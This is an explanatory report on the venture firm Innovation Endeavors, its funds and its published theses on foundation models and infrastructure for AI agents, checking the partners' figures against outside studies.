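# Innovation Endeavors' AI and data infrastructure thesis and portfolio

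## The firm and its stated investment areas

Innovation Endeavors is an early-stage venture capital firm in Palo Alto, California. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, founded it with Dror Berman in 2010. The firm invests in technology companies in fields ranging from databases to drug discovery. Its partners also write about the technologies they invest in. The firm has published essays on large AI models since at least October 2022, and the more recent ones concern the software other companies need to build, run and check AI systems.

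### The funds and Schmidt's role

For its first eight years, the firm invested only Schmidt's money. In *A Super Evolution is Coming* (June 2018), Berman wrote that Schmidt had been the only investor in the first two funds and announced a third, of $333 million, which included outside investors. Schmidt stayed on as "co-founder, non-managing member, and anchor investor", meaning that he committed a large sum to the fund but did not manage it.

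Innovation Endeavors' biography page, *Eric Schmidt*, gives him a different title, "Founding Partner and General Partner", and general partners ordinarily help with management. The 2018 wording applied to one fund, so both descriptions may be accurate. It is unclear from them how much say Schmidt has in choosing companies today.

A fourth fund followed in October 2021. It was probably about $500 million, based on a Hebrew headline in Startupim's press digest, *Innovation Endeavors News*. The fifth fund closed in January 2024 at $630 million, the firm's largest to that date, according to *Innovation Endeavors Closes $630 Million Fund V* (2024), a notice from the firm's lawyers, Cooley. In May 2026, Auchenberg (2026) called the $630 million fund the "current" one in *Joining Innovation Endeavors to double down on technical builders*. The firm had announced no later fund by June 2026.

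AI infrastructure competes for this money with the firm's other investment areas. When the fifth fund closed, Berman described healthcare and biotech as "a core focus" in the trade publication Fierce Biotech's article *Ex-Google CEO's early-stage fund adds $630M with new biotech bets at forefront*. Joel Dudley, then a partner, said in the same article that he would not be surprised if a third of the fund ($210 million) went to the life sciences.

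### How an early-stage firm works, and why it publishes a thesis

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money. Its limited partners, typically endowments, pension funds and wealthy families, commit a fixed sum to a fund. The firm's own partners choose the companies, charge a yearly fee and keep a share of any profit. An early-stage firm invests when a company may have a handful of employees and no revenue. Most such companies return little, so a few have to return many times the amount invested. Investors get their money back only when someone buys the company or it lists on a stock exchange. The firm also holds back part of the fund to buy more shares in the companies that do well. *Venture Firm Data Collective Raises $725 Million to Invest in ‘Deep Tech’* (Marinova, 2019) describes another early-stage firm that reserved some of its new fund for later rounds.

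Innovation Endeavors has invested more than once in Tetrix, a New York company that makes AI software for private-market investors. It announced an investment in September 2024, and in June 2026 it co-led the company's $15 million Series A (usually the first large round of funding) with White Star Capital, according to Fortune's *The SpaceX IPO marks a lopsided win for venture* (2026). The firm planned to back 30 to 35 companies from its fifth fund, according to a TechCrunch report that Startupim summarised. Split evenly and before fees, the fund would provide $18 million to $21 million per company, more than Tetrix's entire Series A, so much of it is presumably for further investments in companies the firm already holds.

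A venture capital thesis is a written view of which technologies and markets will grow, and partners use it to narrow their search. Innovation Endeavors says its "deep, thesis-driven research" gives its partners "a prepared mind" before they meet a founder. An early example is Farm2050, a programme the firm started to support food and farming companies. According to Berman, the staff analysed more than 700 companies and the firm invested in four.

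The firm publishes its thesis to attract founders. The best founders can choose among investors, and an essay that gets the details of database design right will reach people who build databases. Berman ended the 2018 essay by asking founders to get in touch. *A decade of software infrastructure*, which Treybig and Auchenberg published in May 2026, ends with their email addresses.

The firm therefore gains when people believe its forecasts, because the companies it owns shares in will then find customers, staff and further investors more easily. Innovation Endeavors' website lists market analysis alongside announcements of the firm's own investments, under the same subject labels. The partners' views deserve some weight because they see inside many private companies and lose money if they are wrong. But they choose their own examples and have little reason to dwell on the investments that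 failed. *American Dynamism*, published by the larger rival Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), carries a legal notice warning that the companies it mentions "are not representative of all investments" in that firm's funds, and the same caution applies to Innovation Endeavors' examples.

According to Startupim's summary, the firm has backed 115 companies in 14 years, with 34 exits. An exit is a sale or stock market listing at any price, so the number of exits doesn't show how much the investments earned. Claims about market growth or product quality need evidence from people with no financial stake in the outcome.

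### The "Super Evolution"

In the announcement of the third fund, Berman set out a general theory of technical change. The theory concerned the physical and biological world and did not include language models. He said three technologies had matured together.

The first was data. Sensors and gene sequencers were recording things nobody had measured before, and Berman expected 75 billion connected devices by 2025. The second was "ubiquitous computing", by which he meant small computers placed close to the sensors that could compare each new reading with billions of earlier ones and immediately make a prediction. The third was "advanced engineering", meaning robots that run many experiments in parallel and tools such as CRISPR, which edits genes.

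Together, they form a loop in which a sensor takes a reading, a computer predicts what change would help, a machine makes the change, and the sensor records the result. Each pass is an experiment. If passes become cheap and quick enough, a company can try far more ideas than its competitors. Berman wrote that development cycles "that once took years" could now take days. He expected whole industries, including agriculture, logistics and healthcare, to change as a result, and slower companies to fall behind.

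Berman's evidence was three companies the firm had invested in. Planet photographs the Earth's entire land surface from small satellites, which it could design and build in weeks. Zymergen used machine learning and robots to engineer microbes that make new materials. Plenty grew vegetables indoors under hundreds of sensors and ran hundreds of experiments on light and water. These companies are fair illustrations of the loop but weak proof of the theory, because the figures Berman gave were mostly for data collected and money raised ($183 million, $174 million and $226 million). He said Planet's customer list was growing, but gave no revenue for any of the three.

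The reasoning also has a difficulty, because a loop runs only as fast as its slowest step. Better sensors and computers speed up measurement and calculation, but a crop still needs weeks to grow and a drug trial still needs patients. Dudley came close to this point in 2024, when he told Fierce Biotech that finding new antibodies or proteins was not the core problem in drug discovery, and that what counted was getting a drug into the clinic and working in people. The theory should hold best where the whole experiment happens inside a computer, and software is the clearest case.

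### Terms in the firm's AI writing

The essays on AI rely on a few terms that Berman did not need in 2018.

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, such as text from much of the public web, and then adapted to many tasks. The same model can draft a letter, sort complaints by subject and write a computer program. Earlier methods usually needed a separate model for each task.

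Training means showing a model examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. A developer pays for most of the training before the first customer arrives, and pays for inference each time someone asks the model a question.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. For example, if someone wants a meeting room, a plain chatbot can only explain how to book one, while an agent with access to the calendar can look up the free rooms and try to reserve one. If a colleague got there first, the agent reads the error message and tries the next room.

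Software infrastructure means the databases, cloud services and developer tools that programmers use to build applications. One common piece is the data pipeline, a series of programs that collects, cleans and reshapes data for use. A supermarket chain might use one to gather the day's sales from every till, remove duplicate records and put the rest into a single table, which managers use to order the next day's stock.

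### The four investment areas

The firm sorts its investments into four areas, and AI now appears in all of them.

Intelligent software covers applications for people at work. In *Intelligent Software*, Innovation Endeavors' partners predict that machine-assisted work will be the main theme in such software this decade. They want to back design tools for architects and engineers, security products that use new data sources, and "vertical agents", which automate one specialised job. They also want to replace old software and some consulting services with AI. One of their companies, Afresh, applies reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to fresh food ordering in grocery shops.

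The physical economy includes construction, energy, manufacturing, property, transport and food. Innovation Endeavors' *Physical Economy* attributes "the vast majority of global GDP" and virtually all carbon emissions to these sectors. The GDP claim depends on what counts as physical, since national statistics treat property and much of transport as services. The firm's themes include robotics, software for industrial purchasing, faster connections to the electricity grid, and foundation models that predict the weather or propose new materials. Gatik, for instance, makes autonomous vehicles for the "middle mile", the haul between warehouses and shops.

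The firm's engineering health area ranges from laboratory research to patient care. Innovation Endeavors' *Engineering Health* says the firm invests in a future where medicines are "increasingly designed, not discovered". The firm looks for new ways to develop drugs, tools for running clinical trials, AI systems that support doctors' reasoning, and software that takes over hospital administration. Weave Bio, one of its companies, uses language models to prepare the documents that drug regulators require.

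Most of the AI essays address the remaining area, computing infrastructure. The firm defines its areas loosely. Advanced simulation and computer-aided design tools appear under both intelligent software and the physical economy, and the firm has filed an essay about Skylo, which connects ordinary mobile devices to satellites, under computing infrastructure. It would be hard to tell from these labels how much of a fund goes to AI infrastructure.

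### The themes under computing infrastructure

Innovation Endeavors' *Computing Infrastructure* lists six themes. The first is "cloud-native" infrastructure. The partners expect companies to rebuild every category of infrastructure software for the cloud. Their model is how Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, overtook Amazon's Redshift. Redshift originally kept data on the same machines that ran the queries. Snowflake put the data in cheap bulk storage and started up machines only when a customer ran a query. A business that ran one weekly report on ten years of sales records could then pay to store all the records but pay for only a few minutes of computing each week.

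The firm's next stated area is databases and data systems, because it believes data and AI are becoming part of every application. For example, an online shop that recommends products has to look up what a customer bought last month while the page loads, and a database built for monthly accounts may be too slow for that.

The third theme is developer tools for very large, complicated software. Turning a big project's source code into a program that runs, called "building" it, can take a long time or give different results on different machines. One portfolio company makes an open-source tool for fast builds that give the same result on every machine.

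A distributed system is a program that runs on several computers that coordinate over a network. For example, if one person edits a shared document on a train with no signal while another edits it in the office, the software has to reconcile the two copies when the first person reconnects. The partners argue that all applications are becoming distributed, with data and computation spread across the user's device, nearby servers and the cloud. They add that many workloads are growing faster than Moore's Law, the long-run trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A single machine cannot keep up with that growth, so engineers have to divide the work among many.

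Hardware acceleration means running a task on a chip suited to it. Running a neural network consists largely of multiplying numbers, and a graphics processor can do thousands of multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor can. The theme also includes software that makes such chips easier to use and, more speculatively, a company trying to build the first quantum computer of useful size.

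AI infrastructure, the last investment area on the firm's list, covers AI models and the systems for building and running them. For example, a start-up that sells a customer-service chatbot seldom owns the chips it needs, so it sends each question to an inference provider. The provider keeps the model loaded on its own machines, groups requests from many customers and returns the answers. The firm's investments in model developers include Inception, whose founders adapted an image-generation technique to produce text.

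When Innovation Endeavors redesigned its website in 2026, it renamed the area "Advancing computing's core primitives" and moved AI to first among the causes of change in computing, ahead of distributed systems and hardware design. The firm also hired another partner for infrastructure in May 2026, which is a better sign of its intentions because rewording a web page takes little effort.

### The authors of the AI writing

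Davis Treybig is the partner most closely associated with the firm's work on foundation models. He studied computer science and electrical engineering at Duke University and was a product manager at Google, where he worked on the Pixel phone and on Google Assistant's tools for outside developers. He says the Assistant work got him interested in infrastructure. The firm made him a general partner in October 2025, about six years after he joined. Innovation Endeavors' *Announcing Davis Treybig’s promotion to General Partner* credits him with leading seven investments, among them Inception, Extend, Mesa and Bauplan, so he often writes about markets where he has already backed a company.

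In an earlier biography, Innovation Endeavors (2023) listed four investments that Treybig had led: Earthly, Bauplan, Dosu and Pyte. The 2025 announcement lists the first three but omits Pyte. The omission may have nothing to do with how Pyte fared.

Kenneth Auchenberg joined as a partner in New York in May 2026. He helped build VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor, and later led the developer platform at the payments company Stripe, according to Innovation Endeavors' *Kenneth Auchenberg*. He and Treybig published their joint essay on infrastructure to mark his arrival. In his own announcement, Auchenberg named two interests, infrastructure for agents and "sovereign infrastructure", meaning computing, models and data that a country or company keeps under its own control. The first is central to the joint essay, but the second is not among the six trends it describes.

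## The firm's account of foundation models, 2022 to 2025

Innovation Endeavors published three shorter pieces on foundation models before its long slide deck of June 2025. They show how the firm came to believe that a start-up could build a lasting business on a model trained by another company.

### The earlier essays

The firm published *The Biggest Bottleneck for Large Language Model Startups is UX* (2022) a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Founders were already using language models to review code, write advertising copy and sort product feedback. After meeting many of them, the firm concluded that product design ("UX", or user experience) held most of these companies back more than data or modelling did.

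*A Foundation Model Primer* followed in March 2023. Treybig had prepared it for the firm's investing team. He expected foundation models to become part of most products, like relational databases, which store information in linked tables and are used in nearly every business application. The comparison concerns how widely companies will use the models and leaves open who will make money from them.

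Innovation Endeavors' *Mechanisms for test-time compute* (January 2025) is more technical. Test-time compute is the computing a model does while it works on an answer. OpenAI's o1 had recently shown that a model could do better on hard problems if it spent longer on them. The firm described three ways to achieve this:

- **Sampling.** The model writes many answers to the same question, and a majority vote or a verifier picks one.
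- **Long reasoning.** The developer trains the model to write out its working at length, including wrong turns and corrections, before it answers.
- **Search.** The model proposes several possible next steps, a verifier scores them, and the model continues from the best ones.

All three depend on checking answers, either during training or in use. A programmer can run tests on code and a proof checker can confirm a theorem, but no program can easily confirm that a building design is good. The firm therefore suspected that training in reasoning would not carry over well from mathematics and code to fields such as tax or architecture. Start-ups in those fields could build their own verifiers, which would protect them from the large model developers. Some were already replaying their agents' past work, looking for better approaches and training on the results.

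That conclusion suits an investor in start-ups, and later evidence supports only part of it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found similar exponential improvement by general models in several fields outside software, though from different starting levels. But checking the work remained difficult, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

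### The main claims of the 2025 deck

*State of Foundation Models 2025* (Treybig, 2025) reported that one in eight workers worldwide used AI every month, but gave no source for the figure. It also reported that models were becoming ten times cheaper, faster and more capable each year. The 126-slide deck covers research, applications, the market and the companies Treybig would like to fund.

According to Treybig, training a leading model cost close to $500 million. His table of past models runs from $4.5 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to more than $300 million for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. The $500 million figure probably includes more stages of the work than those in the table. In a breakdown he calls illustrative, he puts pre-training (the long first stage on broad data) at $150 million to $300 million, and post-training and data at $50 million to $150 million each, for a total of $250 million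 to $600 million.

He thought agents had begun to work, mainly in narrow jobs. One of his examples is Basis, whose accounting agent makes 30 to 60 model calls to reconcile a month's collections with revenue. It plans the task, fetches the records, runs code and edits a spreadsheet. Long chains like this fail easily. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will finish only 36% of its tasks. A specialist company can add checks for errors common in its field and choose work where a mistake does little harm, such as a first draft that an accountant will review anyway.

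His evidence that general agents had struggled was weaker. For Devin, a coding agent, he quotes one team that found it "rarely worked" and one company that called it their most productive engineer. The company was counting accepted code changes, which does not measure how difficult they were. He concludes that users need to learn what to expect from an agent. By 2026 he had come to think that all agents become coding agents.

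Treybig also advised start-ups to improve the prompt first, then the surrounding software, and to turn to post-training or training a model from scratch only as a "last resort", because new models can make that work obsolete. For example, more than 100 image products had relied on fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own pictures) until newer models could copy a style from pictures in the prompt. Later in the deck he writes that most AI application companies will benefit from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, in their own field. This is consistent with his earlier advice if a company tries the other steps first, but that advice makes training sound less important than he seems to think it is.

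Treybig described the market as "bubbly". Developers of foundation models raised about $33 billion in 2024, roughly a tenth of all venture capital, up from 0.3% two years earlier. Many companies were spending over $50 million a year on training before finding a product people wanted. He also warned about revenue from customers who are merely curious, such as users of AI photo apps. More recent data suggest he was right to worry. Tunguz (2026) found in *The AI Colander* that AI models keep their customers better than mobile games do but worse than social networks.

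### Fitting 880,000 tokens into 60,000

The deck's most useful example concerns the context window. A programmer asks an assistant to review a proposed code change, and Treybig adds up everything that might help. The changed files take 30,000 tokens and the files around them another 50,000. The code that controls user permissions takes 120,000, and a description of the whole project takes 150,000. With documentation, tests, error logs and other material, the total is 880,000 tokens.

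The model in the example has a context window of 128,000 tokens. Treybig assumes that filling more than half of it may confuse the model on a complex question, and that the answer needs 10% to 20% of the window. He arrives at about 60,000 usable tokens, so the assistant can include roughly one token in 15.

The choice is tighter than that, because the assistant can hardly review a change without reading it, and the changed files use up half the space. That leaves room for 30,000 of the other 850,000 tokens, or about one in 28. Treybig's numbers are only rough, though. The 100,000 tokens he allows for the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, would alone exceed the space.

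An assistant deals with the shortage by searching. It might work as follows:

1. The software divides the code and documents into short passages and rules out those that clearly don't apply.
2. A keyword search finds exact matches, such as the name of a function. A second search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and finds relevant passages that use different words.
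3. A slower and more accurate model ranks the best results again.
4. The software removes near-duplicates, shortens long passages and fills the space from the top of the list.

Treybig calls this a constrained optimisation problem. Each passage has a length and an estimated value, and the software looks for the most valuable set that fits within 60,000 tokens. The values depend on one another, because a second copy of the same instructions adds almost nothing. Order matters too, because models reason better over material in some positions than in others. One company told Treybig that it put ten times as much engineering work into retrieval as into models.

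The 15-to-1 ratio depends heavily on the model. Elsewhere in the deck, Treybig puts the largest context windows at about a million tokens. If half of that is usable, the ratio falls below 2 to 1. He still expects retrieval to last because long inputs are slow and expensive, which is a stronger argument than the one about space. In the figures he cites, a model given a million tokens took 68 seconds to begin answering, while nearly all searches over a million documents finished within 0.7 seconds.

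### The companies Treybig wanted to fund

The deck ends with seven areas in which Treybig hoped to find founders.

| Area | Examples of what he wanted |
|---|---|
| Effects of AI-written code | New tools for testing, reviewing and releasing software; code editors for designers and product managers |
| Data as a service | Companies that use voice or email agents to collect information that was too expensive to gather before |
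| Creative tools | Editors that combine AI generation with precise manual control |
| Data for AI | Simulated environments for training agents; expert labelling in specialised fields; verifiers |
| Science and mathematics | Instruments that produce data for AI; systems that propose a material or molecule and then test it; automated proof |
| Infrastructure for AI | Web search, browsers, payments and isolated computing environments for agents; easier ways to share graphics processors |
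| Foundation model systems | Tools for testing and tuning products that make many model calls; verifiers for hire |

Four of the seven areas include checking a model's output, which follows from the January essay. When a model can easily produce a thousand candidate programs or molecules, most of the remaining effort goes into finding out which ones work. The firm's 2026 thesis begins in the infrastructure entry, and Treybig had already noted that agents created 80% of the databases on one service, Neon.

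### How long a model lasts

Axios' *AI models' supersonic progress, in 120 slides* repeated two of Treybig's figures on how quickly models become outdated: new models typically spend three weeks at the top of the usage charts, and frontier models (the most capable at a given time) "depreciate on a 6–12 month timescale". Both figures could be true, since a model can lose popularity long before it loses its value.

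The three-week figure comes from *The Intelligence Consolidation*, a newsletter essay by tmychow based on usage of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Half the models that entered OpenRouter's top five stayed there for three weeks or less, and the average stay was just over six weeks. In his summary, Treybig claimed that the typical model is obsolete "within 3 weeks of launch". The data don't support that, because a model that drops out of the top five may still have many users.

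*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is a more thorough study of OpenRouter. It found that the leading model usually held first place for a few months, while Tunguz put the average at 41 days. It also found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly took users from older versions, so Anthropic kept the customers when the older model lost its place. OpenRouter's customers can switch models very easily, so turnover is probably slower among companies that buy directly from a developer.

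To support the 6–12 month claim, Treybig compares OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost over $100 million to train, with DeepSeek-VL, an open model that a Chinese company released a year later for under $10 million. The comparison is poor because DeepSeek-VL is a small model for interpreting images together with text, and small models cost less to train than large ones. Treybig gives no test result to show that DeepSeek-VL matched GPT-4 at anything.

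Two other reports give better evidence for the claim. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in *Are open models catching up* that, in each new generation, open models took half as long to catch up as in the one before. But a developer that falls behind technically does not lose all its sales. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability but still handled under 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter.

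### Checking the growth figures

Treybig bases his claim that every technical measure improves more than tenfold a year on a slide with three rows, for context windows, price and training compute. His figures roughly support the claim for context windows, which grew from between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens in January 2023 to a million in spring 2025, a factor of about 9 to 16 a year.

The price row has the wrong units. Treybig gives the cost per token of a GPT-4-level model as "$100 million" in January 2023 and "$.1 million" in spring 2025. He presumably meant $100 and $0.10 per million tokens, a thousandfold drop. The starting date is also wrong, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

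The fall was large, though perhaps smaller than Treybig thought. EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* reports a 200-fold fall between March 2023 and February 2025 for models above a fixed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the fall over Treybig's period would be about 320-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. The rate varies greatly with the task, and Epoch AI earlier found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. "More than tenfold" is therefore a reasonable summary for price. Customers' bills did not fall as much, because many customers moved to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average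 price paid per token stayed roughly constant.

The training-compute row contains the largest error. Treybig puts the compute for a frontier model in spring 2025 at about 10^28 arithmetic operations. According to tmychow, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100 chips for three months. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so the whole run could not have exceeded:

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

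tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used about ten times as much physical compute. That gives a ceiling of 6 × 10^26, and Treybig's figure is at least 16 times higher. It also conflicts with his training costs. If GPT-4 cost $63 million, as tmychow estimates, 10^28 operations at the same price would cost more than $10 billion.

Epoch AI's data also show slower growth in training compute than Treybig's figures, which would require it to grow 60-fold each year. The investment firm BOND used the data in a 2025 slide deck to show growth of 360% a year, or 4.6-fold.

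Treybig's claim about task length has held up better. Axios quotes him as writing that the length of task a model can "reliably do" doubles every seven months. The figure comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs for it. But it refers to tasks that a model completes half the time, so "reliably" is an overstatement. Doubling every seven months is also only about 3.3-fold growth a year, well short of the tenfold improvement he claims for intelligence in the same summary.

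Progress has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) kept the seven-month doubling time for the whole period since 2019, but found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold growth a year) and 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). Part of the change came from METR's choice of tasks, and by May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the trend is weaker evidence about other work.

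Treybig also made smaller mistakes. He gives the annual revenue of Cursor, a code editor, as about $100 million on one slide and about $1 billion on another, probably because he updated only one of them. He expands GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, as "Guided Reinforcement Preference Optimization", but it stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The "group" is a set of answers the model writes to one question, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one of four answers to a maths problem is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above the average, so training makes answers like it more likely.

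### Portfolio companies and missing subjects

Many of the companies in the deck are in the firm's portfolio, which Treybig does not mention where he uses them as examples. Tetrix appears under search, Cadstrom under tools for engineers, and LightTable among other promising start-ups. He recommends Bauplan to readers interested in data pipelines for agents. The second slide credits Capsule with editing the video version.

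The second-to-last slide, about the author, names Bauplan and Capsule among the firm's investments, along with AlphaSense, Trunk Tools and Dosu, which also appear as examples. It omits Tetrix, Cadstrom and LightTable, although the firm had announced its investment in Tetrix nine months earlier. A reader who stopped at the market analysis could not tell which of the promising companies Treybig had a stake in.

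The deck contains almost nothing about the risks of AI to the public. Treybig devotes one slide to whether artificial general intelligence is close and another to which jobs and businesses AI will destroy, but none to misuse, safety testing or the control of advanced systems. He treats interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, mainly as a possible way to steer products. The omission matters even in a deck for founders, because a company that sells agents to hospitals or banks has to know how those agents can fail.

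Innovation Endeavors does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. In May and June of that year, Treybig wrote instead about coding agents and the databases and cloud services they use.

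## The 2026 thesis on infrastructure for AI agents

In *A decade of software infrastructure*, Treybig and Auchenberg argue that databases, cloud services and developer tools were designed for people, but agents are becoming their main users. They expect new companies to rebuild most of these products. Two other 2026 essays by Treybig contain most of the technical detail.

### The six trends

1. Coding agents will change how companies make software. The tools for storing, reviewing and monitoring code assume that one person writes each change and another checks it. Agents write code faster than people can review it, so Treybig and Auchenberg expect every one of these tools to need a replacement.
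2. Engineers will redesign infrastructure for agents, which send many small requests in bursts. Commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main site for storing code, grew more than 14-fold in a year. Some start-ups that build apps on request can't use GitHub, because they create new projects faster than it allows.
3. All agents will become coding agents, because writing a program is the most general way to get something done on a computer. Companies that sell tools to programmers could then sell them to anyone who runs an agent.
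4. APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another, will replace apps. If an assistant operates a service on the user's behalf, the service needs no screens of its own, and the assistant can generate a form or chart when the user wants one.
5. Coding models will choose the infrastructure. People tend to buy from well-known companies, and Treybig and Auchenberg think agents will give specialised products a better chance.
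6. Machine learning infrastructure is at an early stage. As the market grows it will divide, and they expect hundreds of inference companies, each suited to particular models and workloads.

The predictions about apps and inference companies have the least support. Treybig and Auchenberg give no example of a product that has dropped its screens, and a payroll manager may still want to see the same table every month. Inference providers save money by grouping requests from many customers, which favours large companies over hundreds of small ones.

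Auchenberg's second theme, sovereign infrastructure, depends on politics. Auchenberg argues that computing, data and networks are moving back inside national borders, a shift that could continue even if agents stopped improving.

### A model with its own computer

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, for people who don't program. Customers were already using Claude Code for email and to-do lists. In a 2025 deck Treybig had described general agents as struggling, but now argued in *All agents will become coding agents* that coding agents would spread to every kind of work.

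The design gives a model a file system, a terminal for typing commands to the computer, and the ability to write and run code. Suppose an investor asks an agent to score 200 companies on their accounts. An agent that uses one tool at a time fetches and reads one company's accounts, decides what to do next, and repeats this 200 times. If each set of accounts takes up 2,000 tokens, the model has to read 400,000 tokens. A coding agent instead writes one short program that fetches all the accounts, calculates the scores and saves them in a table, so the model reads only the table. The program also does the arithmetic exactly, whereas language models often make mistakes with numbers.

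The file system also saves space in the context window, because the agent keeps documents and tool instructions in files and opens them only when it needs them. If a customer uploads an unfamiliar type of file, the agent can write a program to read it.

Running code that nobody has checked is dangerous, so each agent needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes can't damage anything else. Treybig expects nearly every AI start-up to need one. He also expects demand for systems that test an agent's throwaway programs within seconds and without human help.

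Treybig's argument is convincing for work that involves a lot of data, but "all agents" goes too far. An agent that only tells customers where their parcels are would gain little from a terminal, and having one could let an attacker who tricked the agent do more harm. His evidence is mostly that start-ups have adopted the design. He also points out that Claude Code took customers from the older code editors Cursor and Windsurf, but Anthropic's models and prices may explain that just as well.

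### Snapshots and branching

Treybig's *How Agents Use Systems Differently* (May 2026) describes what engineers would have to change. It begins with snapshots, records of a system's state that a user can restore later. Agents make many mistakes but recover well if they can return to an earlier state. For example, an agent that deletes all the phone numbers while tidying a customer table can restore the table from a snapshot and try again. Treybig's example is Replit, a service with its own snapshot system and an agent that builds apps from a user's description.

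Branching lets several agents work from the same starting point. Three agents might each try a different way to speed up a shop's order system. Each works on its own branch, so none can disturb the others or the live shop. The agents then test the results, merge the best branch into the original and discard the rest.

Copying the whole database for each branch would take a lot of storage, so databases use copy-on-write. A new branch contains no data, only a reference to the original. When an agent changes a record, the database copies the small block that contains it and changes the copy. The branch still shares everything else with the original. If ten agents branch a 100-gigabyte database and each changes 50 megabytes, full copies would take up 1,000 gigabytes, while copy-on-write would take up only half a gigabyte.

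Neon, a cloud version of the open-source database PostgreSQL, offers this kind of branching. Like Snowflake, it stores data separately from the machines that process it and runs those machines only when someone needs them. That suits Replit, whose users create many small apps that few people open. Treybig and Auchenberg say nothing else made PostgreSQL affordable for Replit's kind of business, though they give no prices. Treybig's other examples include Bauplan and Mesa, two of the firm's investments.

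### Rapid scaling

Treybig compares a human data analyst with an agent. The analyst runs a query, studies the result for a few minutes and writes the next query, so an investigation may take an hour. The agent runs the same queries back to back in under a minute.

Suppose an investigation needs 12 queries, and each occupies a machine for four seconds. A person or an agent would then use 48 seconds of computing. Sixty analysts working over the same hour would need 2,880 seconds, which one machine could provide if their queries were evenly spaced. If 60 agents start together and have to finish within a minute, the company needs 2,880 ÷ 60 = 48 machines. If it rents them for the full hour, they sit idle for the other 59 minutes and the company wastes 98% of its money.

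The remedy is a service that starts machines almost instantly and charges only for the time they run. Separate storage helps a new machine begin work without first copying the data. Treybig cites figures from the data company Databricks, whose Lakebase database has a median computing time of under ten seconds.

The agents could also wait in a queue. Ten machines would finish all 60 investigations in about five minutes, so the need for rapid scaling depends on how long customers are willing to wait. But queues have problems too. Treybig cites research from the database company MongoDB in which agents' rapid retries overwhelmed the mechanisms that normally protect a busy system.

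A database could also reduce the load by reusing answers. If one agent asks for January's sales and another later asks for January's and February's, the database can reuse the first answer and look up only February's.

### How well current databases branch

Treybig acknowledges that branching is still slow and quotes the main test of it, *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026). The test simulated five workloads on Neon, Dolt and several other systems. At each step, a program created a branch, changed the data, ran queries to judge the result and sometimes deleted the branch. One workload was Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions and spends more time on the promising ones. No system finished all five workloads within the two hours allowed for each.

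| Workload | Steps required | Neon completed | Dolt completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Ang and colleagues compared Dolt with Neon and found that databases built for fast branching read data 5 to 4,000 times more slowly as branches deepened, and that databases built for fast data operations took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create or switch branches. Dolt creates a branch almost instantly by adding a pointer to a tree of stored data, but it has to search that tree for every read, and all its branches share one server. Neon gives each branch its own machine, which keeps reads fast but makes branches slow to start. Its cloud service allowed only 20 active branches at a time.

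The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neon because Ang and colleagues ran Dolt on their own server but reached Neon over a network, which added to Neon's delays. Dolt's worst figure, meanwhile, applies to heavy use. When only one branch was active, the number of other branches didn't affect reading speed, and Dolt fetched single records faster than Neon.

The results support Treybig's claim that a technical gap exists, but they don't show how many customers need a product that fills it. Ang and colleagues based the workloads partly on what they expect agents to do. *Serving Our AI Overlords* (2025) also predicts that agents will create and discard many database branches, so some researchers outside the firm share the idea. Ang and colleagues also cite some evidence that branching would be useful, a result in which tree search raised an agent's success rate on terminal tasks from 3.4% to 30.6%.

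### How agents choose tools

Treybig and Auchenberg write that agents "act like rational, fully informed actors". They say an agent will try ten databases in an afternoon and choose the right one every time, without bias. They also predict that some start-ups will win almost entirely by marketing to agents, using an equivalent of search engine optimisation. These claims conflict, because a buyer that tests every product and never makes a mistake has little use for marketing, though clear documentation could still help it.

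Experiments suggest that the marketing would work. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. The protocol gives the model a tool's name, description and list of inputs, but not its code. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models on pairs of email tools that did the same job. When one tool's "to" field was renamed "recipient_id", the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time.

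The models may have guessed, reasonably, that "recipient_id" meant an account number, but a fully informed buyer would not have to guess. The models did better when the difference mattered. When the user wanted to copy in a second person and only one tool allowed it, all five models chose that tool. Li and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or down to its minimum, so the bias may be smaller in ordinary use.

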